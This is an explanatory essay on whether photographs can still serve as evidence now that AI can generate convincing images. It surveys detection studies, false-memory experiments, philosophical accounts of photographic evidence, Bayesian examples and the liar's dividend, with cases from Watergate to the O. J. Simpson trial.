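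A wholly generated picture may have no seam between original and edited parts, since one process made all of it. Investigators look for traces of that process. Cardenuto, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Age of Synthetic Realities*, divide these into visible mistakes and noise fingerprints. Their examples of mistakes include a hand with six fingers, a wheelchair whose seat and wheels face different ways, and a lake that reflects the wrong clouds. They expected such mistakes to become rarer. Noise fingerprints are patterns too faint to see, and researchers have used them to recognise generated pictures and to identify which generator made them. Many current detectors are trained on large collections of real and generated images, so they can miss pictures from a new generator.

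A photograph edited with AI is part photograph and part generated image. If the software fills in only the selected area, the noise there may differ from the noise in the rest of the picture, as it does when part of another photograph is pasted in. Tools that redraw the whole picture can remove this difference. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) describes local edits as much harder to detect than fully synthetic images. In a test with 400 pictures for *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a detector also did better on wholly generated images than on partly edited ones. People tend to miss partly edited images too, although these are the fakes most likely to have an original.

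Laboratory scores often come from clean files, which are rare among pictures in circulation. Microsoft's team reported that its detector was right more than 95 percent of the time on real and generated images. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) tested detection after pictures had been sent over the internet and after they had been re-digitised, for instance by photographing a screen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general AI model, detected 85 percent of the fakes in their original form, 71 percent after transmission and 62 percent after re-digitisation. GramNet, a purpose-built detector, kept detecting about 80 percent of the fakes, but the share of real photographs it accepted as real fell from 75 percent to 62 percent after re-digitisation. A forger can easily exploit this weakness, since photographing a screen takes only a few seconds.

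Newer AI models can do much better, depending on the images. On the same portraits that Kim and Kim had shown to people, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8 percent in July 2026, ahead of participants in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught every fake but also called 22.7 percent of the real photographs AI-generated. Tan and colleagues' four models never rejected a real evidence photograph, but on average they caught only 5.9 percent of the fakes from Gemini 3 Pro Image.

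The July 2026 models were tested on year-old portraits, after being given four labelled examples. Tan and colleagues tested somewhat older models against generators of about the same age as those models, without examples. The subjects also differed, so it's hard to say how much each difference mattered. But a fraudster can pick the newest generator, while the shop can only use detectors that already exist. Tan's result is therefore more relevant to the shop, since a high score on year-old fakes is mainly useful for sorting pictures of that age.

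### Does a realistic fake persuade better?

A crude fake, or even a sentence with no picture, may be as persuasive as a fake that nobody can recognise. Some of the most striking evidence for the power of fake photographs comes from memory research that predates AI image generators.

In 2002 Kimberley Wade and three colleagues obtained childhood photographs of 20 adults from their relatives and pasted each person's younger self into a picture of a hot-air balloon ride that had never taken place. Over three interviews, participants looked at this picture along with genuine ones and tried to remember each event. By the end, half reported at least some memory of the ride.

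*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok, Loftus and co-authors, 2024; presented at a conference in 2025) updated this research with a study of 200 people. Participants looked at a set of photographs and then did an unrelated task. One group of 50 then saw the same photographs again, while the other three groups saw, respectively, AI-edited versions, AI videos made from the originals, and AI videos made from the edited versions. People in the last group reported about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again.

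Wade counted people who came to remember a childhood event that never happened, after days of trying. The newer study counted mistakes about pictures that people had seen shortly before, so it can't show that AI is better or worse than Photoshop at planting memories. It does suggest a new way for false memories to arise by accident. Pataranutaporn and colleagues imagine a phone that automatically removes bystanders from a photograph of what turns out to be a crime scene, whereas with Photoshop somebody had to decide to remove them. The phone's owner later looks at the picture and honestly testifies that nobody else was there.

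Neither experiment shows that the picture was necessary. Wade's had no group that only heard about the balloon. When she and Maryanne Garry later compared the doctored photograph with a short written account of the ride, the written account produced more false memories. This may be because readers fill in a story with details from their own lives, whereas a photograph already shows them what the balloon looked like.

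In two studies, fake video was no more convincing than text. For *Face/Off*, researchers told 436 people about film remakes that don't exist, such as a version of The Matrix starring Will Smith. On average, 49 percent falsely remembered a remake, and deepfake clips produced no more false memories than simple written descriptions. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger found that deepfake videos of invented political scandals convinced nearly half of their American participants. Headlines and audio recordings of the same stories convinced about as many.

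These results support the sceptics who think demand matters more than technology. They also fit the truthiness experiments, in which an ordinary photograph could shift belief slightly even though it proved nothing. Guo and colleagues' result for realistic pictures can't settle the question, because nobody in their study saw the headlines without pictures.

The experiments mostly concern claims that people were willing to accept on somebody's word. An unknown film remake is believable, and nobody in the study stood to lose money by believing in it. But a shop won't refund a vase just because the customer describes a crack in it, and few people would send money to a marine engineer who had no photograph. When people insist on seeing something, a description isn't enough, and a realistic fake may convince them when a crude one wouldn't.

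## Can photographs still serve as evidence when any of them might be generated?

A shop that asks a customer for a photograph of a broken vase treats the photograph as better evidence than the customer's word. Philosophers have tried to explain why a photograph should be better evidence, usually by asking how it differs from a drawing. Their explanations lead to different views of what we lose when any photograph might be generated.

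### Queen Victoria's dog

In 1984 the philosopher Kendall Walton argued that photographs are transparent: we literally see things through them, as we do through a telescope. Regina Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, illustrates this with Queen Victoria's Pekingese, Looty, whom Friedrich Keyl painted in 1861 and William Bambridge photographed in 1865. On Walton's view, we see Looty herself when we look at the photograph, but only a representation that depends on Keyl when we look at the painting.

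This sounds odd, since Looty died well over a century ago, but there is a real difference behind it. If Looty had had a torn ear, the photograph would have shown it even if Bambridge hadn't noticed. The painting would have shown it only if Keyl had noticed it and decided to include it. (Walton himself wasn't making a point about evidence. Other philosophers took his idea in that direction.)

In 2004, Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin denied that we literally see Looty, because seeing a thing normally tells us where it is in relation to us, and an old photograph doesn't. They argued that photographs are valuable because they carry a lot of information about how things looked. Viewers also know that photographs in general are reliable in this way, so they can learn from one without knowing anything about the photographer.

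Both accounts explain why a photograph doesn't need anyone to vouch for it. Cavedon-Taylor's survey *Deepfakes* quotes the philosopher Richard Moran on a photograph taken in a park. The photograph is just as good a document if we learn that the photographer isn't offering it as a true record, or if a timer took it. But if a man tells us what happened in the park and then says he made it up, we no longer have any reason to believe him.

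People have a strong habit of seeing a photograph as the real thing it shows. Crippen's *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which people saw two paintings of Jesus and two film stills of actors playing him. They said both paintings showed Jesus, even though the two men looked different, but they mostly tried to name the actors in the stills. People would presumably try to name the actor in a generated picture of Jesus too, although there isn't one.

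Generated images don't make genuine photographs less transparent. Bambridge's picture still shows Looty as it did in 1865. But a viewer who can't tell a photograph from a generated image doesn't know whether she is looking at a real dog, and has to find out where the picture came from.

### Checking the tape

Most of what we know about public events comes from what other people say. Rini argues that recordings help keep those people honest, and calls them an "epistemic backstop", meaning that they catch errors and lies we would otherwise miss.

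Recordings serve as evidence partly by correcting false statements. For months in 1974, Richard Nixon and his aides denied that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. Then he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. Even his closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned within weeks.

Rini thinks recordings matter even more because the possibility of being on tape gives people a reason to tell the truth. After Donald Trump fired James Comey as head of the FBI in 2017, Comey gave an account of their private conversations. Trump tweeted that Comey had "better hope that there are no 'tapes'", but never produced any. Many observers believed Comey more because he had known that a president might record his own office.

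This part of her argument is more speculative. She suspects that people have told fewer falsehoods since recording became widespread, but she supports this with examples rather than measurements. She limits the claim to public events, since few people expect to be recorded at home.

She fears a series of "backstop crises", public quarrels in which someone dismisses a damning recording as fake and nobody can prove otherwise. After enough of these, she expects people to treat every recording as testimony that is only as good as the reputation of whoever supplied it. A recording could then no longer settle a dispute between two people's accounts.

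Rini suggests that Photoshop already caused part of this problem. Photographs may have lost their special standing years ago, and nobody noticed because video was there to back them up. When a strange photograph of Joe Biden apparently sucking his wife's finger circulated in 2019, a journalist looked for and found a video of the same event. "We're falling down one ledge at a time," Rini told Axios for *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019). She wasn't sure there was anything to fall back on after video.

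If she is right, the calm after Photoshop is a poor guide to the present, because it depended partly on being able to check claims against video. Fact-checkers who tracked the 2026 war with Iran found generated videos as well as generated pictures, so video no longer proves much. In 2016, Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter, and pointed out that none of the many cameras present had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles, which were convincing because hardly anyone could have faked them overnight at the time.

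### How much should a photograph change your mind?

Another philosopher, Don Fallis, describes the damage in terms of information in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), using Brian Skyrms's account of signals. On this account, a signal carries information that something is true if the signal is more likely when the thing is true than when it is false, and the bigger the difference, the more information it carries. Fallis compares videos to the stripes of the venomous coral snake. Some harmless king snakes have similar stripes, and the more of them there are, the less a bird learns from seeing stripes. Similarly, genuine recordings carry less information as fakes become more common.

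The same reasoning applies to photographs, and some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose there is a rumour that a mayor took a bribe, and that before seeing any picture you think there is a 10 percent chance that it's true. If it is true, there is a 50 percent chance that a photograph of the handover turns up. If it is false, there is a 0.5 percent chance that somebody produces a convincing fake. Then a photograph appears. The usual formula for updating a belief, Bayes' rule, gives

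(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.005) = 0.05 / 0.0545 ≈ 92%

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such rumours, 100 are true, and 50 of those come with a genuine photograph. The other 900 are false, and four or five of those come with a fake. More than 90% of the photographs are therefore genuine.

Now suppose that faking gets easier, and the chance that a false rumour comes with a fake photograph rises to 5 percent. There are still 50 genuine photographs, but there are now 45 fakes, so seeing a photograph raises your belief in the rumour to only 53 percent. The genuine photographs are weaker evidence than before, even though they haven't changed and most false rumours still have no fake picture.

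The absence of a photograph is about as informative as before. If no picture turns up, your belief should fall from 10 percent to about 5 percent at either rate of faking. It is still fair to ask why nobody has a picture, but having one no longer adds much support to the claim.

It is hard to know which rate to use. Keith Raymond Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, favors the likelihood that convincing fakes will turn up, given what people can do and what they want to do. Motive matters because it affects how far a source can be trusted. Used-car lots, for example, are bad places to learn about used cars because the people there have a reason to lie. Harris also considers two other measures of the threat. Counting the relevant fakes that exist ignores those that somebody could easily have made. Looking only at whether people can make fakes is also inadequate, because people have long been able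 to fake photographs and nobody concludes that photographs are worthless.

Harris's account explains why a video of a politician using a slur deserves more suspicion than one of the same politician uttering a platitude. The two are equally easy to fake, but hardly anyone would bother to fake the platitude. It also means that the share of AI images on the internet is nearly useless for judging a particular picture. A photograph of a mayor taking a bribe is much more likely to be fake than one of him opening a library, because his enemies have a motive to fake the bribe.

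Even when a picture is genuine, a belief based on it may be true partly by luck. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, Matthews and Kidd imagine a radiologist who correctly judges from a scan that a patient is healthy, unaware that an attacker has added fake tumours to every other scan in the batch. They doubt that she knows the patient is healthy, since she could so easily have picked up another scan. Philosophers disagree about cases like this, but a hospital that discovered the attack would want to repeat the genuine scan along with the rest.

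### Less information, or a different thing?

Habgood-Coote reads Rini as describing a change in kind, from something like seeing an event to something like hearing about it, and Fallis as describing a change of degree, from a very informative source to a less informative one. Habgood-Coote thinks only the change in kind would justify talk of an apocalypse.

A change of degree can do more damage than this suggests. Suppose three people see the photograph of the mayor. Before seeing it, a supporter thought there was a 2 percent chance that he took the bribe, an undecided voter thought 10 percent, and a critic thought 50 percent. The table shows how likely each should think it is afterwards.

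| Viewer | Belief before | After, if fakes appear 0.5% of the time | After, if fakes appear 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 2% | 67% | 17% |
| Undecided | 10% | 92% | 53% |
| Critic | 50% | 99% | 91% |

When fakes are rare, the photograph persuades all three that the mayor probably took the money, as the tape persuaded Nixon's defenders. When fakes are ten times as common, the critic is still nearly certain the mayor took it, while the supporter thinks the rumour is false even after seeing the photograph, and both are being reasonable. A higher rate of fakes is enough to stop the photograph from bringing people who disagree to the same conclusion, as Rini feared.

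Corroboration is one way to keep photographs useful as evidence. Habgood-Coote suggests in a footnote that recordings may never have been the foundation Rini takes them for, and that we may check different sources against one another, with none more basic than the rest. The voter example gives this some support. If a second, independent photograph of the handover appears, the undecided voter's belief rises from 53 back to 92 percent, even at the higher rate of faking. But a second photograph adds nothing if forgers supply a matching one as often as honest witnesses do, and generators make matching pictures easy to produce. A bank record or a witness with no link to the photographer would help more.

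### The thermometer and the people behind it

Habgood-Coote mainly replies that we have always had to rely on other people to gain knowledge from photographs. He begins with Dominic Lopes, who noted in 2016 that newsrooms had largely switched from film to digital cameras, which make manipulation easy, without catastrophe. Lopes thought people still trusted photographs because in journalism and similar work "photo-manipulation is unprofessional, and is punished".

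Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it to have done their jobs properly, even though she doesn't seem to be trusting any particular person and it makes no sense to blame the thermometer if it is wrong. Sandy Goldberg calls this diffuse reliance. Habgood-Coote argues that we rely in the same way on the whole practice of making and publishing photographs, and that a picture is trustworthy when people follow the practice's rules well enough.

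This explains why archaeologists accept each other's drawings of excavated objects as good evidence, which the contrast between cameras and pencils doesn't explain. The drawings are trusted because they follow strict conventions. It also fits the history of news photography, where trust depended on checking camera files and firing people who broke the rules.

Deceptive fakes break the rules of this practice, but so do misleading edits and false captions, and people broke the rules long before AI. Habgood-Coote concludes that fakes lower the standing of recordings without transforming it. Goldberg doesn't say how much people can still learn when many participants break the rules, but Habgood-Coote thinks they can learn a fair amount unless the violations are catastrophic. He points out that earlier fakery wasn't catastrophic. However, that fakery probably included few realistic pictures of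 invented events, at least in twentieth-century news.

### Pictures from outside the practice

Professional rules can't be the only reason people trusted photographs, because most people who post pictures, such as a bystander who films an arrest, have no editor who could punish them, and viewers trusted their pictures anyway. Rini points out that smartphone videos of police brutality against Black Americans gave people a way to confront a public that hadn't believed their word. The bystanders had no professional reputation, so viewers relied on the fact that a passer-by with a phone could hardly have invented the scene.

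Habgood-Coote's partial answer is that diffuse reliance can include relying on phone makers, reporters and other witnesses to expose a fake. Goldberg has analysed the reasoning "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now", which people can also apply to fakes. If a famous video of an arrest were fake, we would probably have heard by now. This reasoning works well for a video that millions of people have seen and journalists have spent a week on, but not for one that appeared ten minutes ago or a picture sent privately to one person.

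So his reply supports the continuity claim for newspapers, courts and scientific journals, to the extent that they enforce their rules, but not for strangers' pictures, where the difficulty of faking prevented much of the deception that editors prevented elsewhere. Habgood-Coote might not object to this conclusion. He says he isn't arguing that deepfakes are harmless, and that we should be designing better rules for making and sharing recordings. He also suggests removing free deepfake tools from the internet, which suggests he thinks the technology makes some difference.

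### Asking who published it

Harris proposes judging a picture by the source that supplies it. In *Real Fakes*, he compares this to Halloween: even if some people did tamper with sweets, children could still safely visit the houses their parents trusted. In his essay *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, he adds that judging the source was always necessary, because people could mislead with video by slowing it down, using a lookalike or lying about where it came from.

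A photograph can still be strong evidence if a newspaper has checked it well. Suppose the newspaper's checks leave a 0.1 percent chance that it publishes a fake when the rumour about the mayor is false, and it publishes a photograph half the time when the rumour is true. A photograph in that newspaper should then raise the undecided voter's belief from 10 to 98 percent, compared with 92 percent for an unchecked picture when fakes were rare. Even the mayor's supporter, who started at 2 percent, should reach 91 percent.

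But the source has to do some checking. A friend who forwards the photograph may be honest, but if she has no way of telling whether it is genuine, the risk of a fake is still 5 percent. People are used to asking whether a source would lie to them, but with generated images they also have to ask whether the source could have found out that the image was fake.

Strict checks also keep out genuine pictures. If the newspaper can verify only a tenth of the genuine photographs it would once have printed, a published one raises the undecided voter's belief to 85 percent instead of 98, and most true stories appear without a picture. Harris concedes that people who rely only on trusted channels will miss some truths. Strict checks most disadvantage witnesses whom no newspaper knows, such as the bystander filming the arrest.

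Trusting sources can also backfire, as Harris acknowledges. Widely trusted broadcasters showed the 1969 Moon landing live, and some viewers still decided that the film director Stanley Kubrick had helped to stage it. Other people trust a source so much that they overlook obvious signs of manipulation. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, who judged a deepfake video more reliable when they had heard that the supposed witness was highly credible. A warning about deepfakes lowered their trust, most of all among those who had heard the witness praised.

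### The liar's dividend

As fakes become more common, genuine pictures become easier to dismiss. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend in 2019. If the mayor in the example says that the photograph is fake, an undecided voter should give him an 8 percent chance of being right when fakes are rare and a 47 percent chance when they are common, even if he offers no evidence. The same change helps an innocent mayor whose enemies did fake the picture, which is why nobody can remove the dividend by telling the public to be less suspicious.

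Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether such denials work. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, they described real political scandals, each followed by an invented response from the politician involved. Some responses played on uncertainty about what is true, and others called on supporters to rally against the politician's opponents. Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician among voters of different parties. According to Williamson's summary, *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, claiming "fake news" also worked better than apologising or saying nothing.

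The denials worked when people had read about the scandal, but were largely ineffective when there was a video of it. They didn't reduce general trust in the media. In another experiment, a fact-check could wipe out the politician's gains.

These results partly support both sides of the debate. The dividend was largest for written reports, which politicians could deny long before AI, so much of it isn't new. But denials worked less well against video, as Rini's account of the backstop would predict. The study came out in February 2024, when convincing fake video was much harder to make, so its finding about video may already be out of date. It compared text with video, so it doesn't show how well a politician could deny a photograph.

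Politicians have begun to dismiss real videos as AI-generated. In September 2025, a clip showed somebody throwing things out of an upper window of the White House. The president's press office had already explained that a contractor was doing maintenance, but Trump told reporters that the video was probably AI-generated. He then said that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI. The same month, Venezuela's communications minister suggested that American footage of a strike on a boat was AI-generated, although the strike had happened.

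Lawyers have already used the possibility of AI fakes to challenge evidence in court. The entry *Liar's dividend* on Kris Yotam's wiki describes how Tesla's lawyers argued that a court couldn't use Elon Musk's past statements about self-driving cars because they might be deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument. The lawyer for Guy Reffitt, whom prosecutors accused of taking a handgun to the Capitol riot of January 2021, suggested that some of the evidence against him might be AI-generated, but a jury convicted him. Courts can demand the original file and question the person who made it, so a denial without evidence carries less weight in court than on television.

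People can also wrongly call a video fake without lying. Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had a stroke and was out of sight for months before he appeared in a video in late 2018. Some of his opponents thought he was dead and the video was a deepfake. Rini says this now seems unlikely, since Bongo later reappeared, but the accusation contributed to an attempted coup.

### "That's not my body"

Liars could dismiss real photographs as fakes well before AI. In November 1963 the Dallas police showed Lee Harvey Oswald a photograph of himself holding a rifle like the one that had killed President Kennedy. Oswald said that someone had pasted his face onto another man's body. His wife testified that she had taken the picture, and experts working for Congress in the 1970s found no sign of fakery, but some people still believe him.

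In the early years of Photoshop, other photographs of the same event could undermine a claim that a picture was forged. In 1996, when the families of two murder victims sued O. J. Simpson, he denied ever owning the unusual Bruno Magli shoes that had left bloody prints at the scene. A newspaper photographer's picture from 1993 showed him wearing a pair. An expert for Simpson testified that the picture was a forgery. Then another photographer turned out to have about 30 more pictures of Simpson in the same shoes on the same day, and the jury found Simpson responsible for the deaths.

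Before AI image generators, people could sometimes dismiss a photograph by saying it was photoshopped, but that claim was harder to defend. Anyone who made it about a convincing picture had to suppose that a skilled forger had gone to a lot of trouble, and a court could ask who the forger was and examine the negative. If a second photographer had 30 matching pictures, forging them all would have required a very unlikely conspiracy. Today one person could generate 30 matching pictures in an afternoon, so the number of pictures would prove much less.

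The publication date of one photograph in the Simpson case would be as strong evidence today as it was then. A football newsletter printed the picture, taken by the second photographer, in November 1993, seven months before the murders, when nobody had any reason to care about Simpson's shoes.
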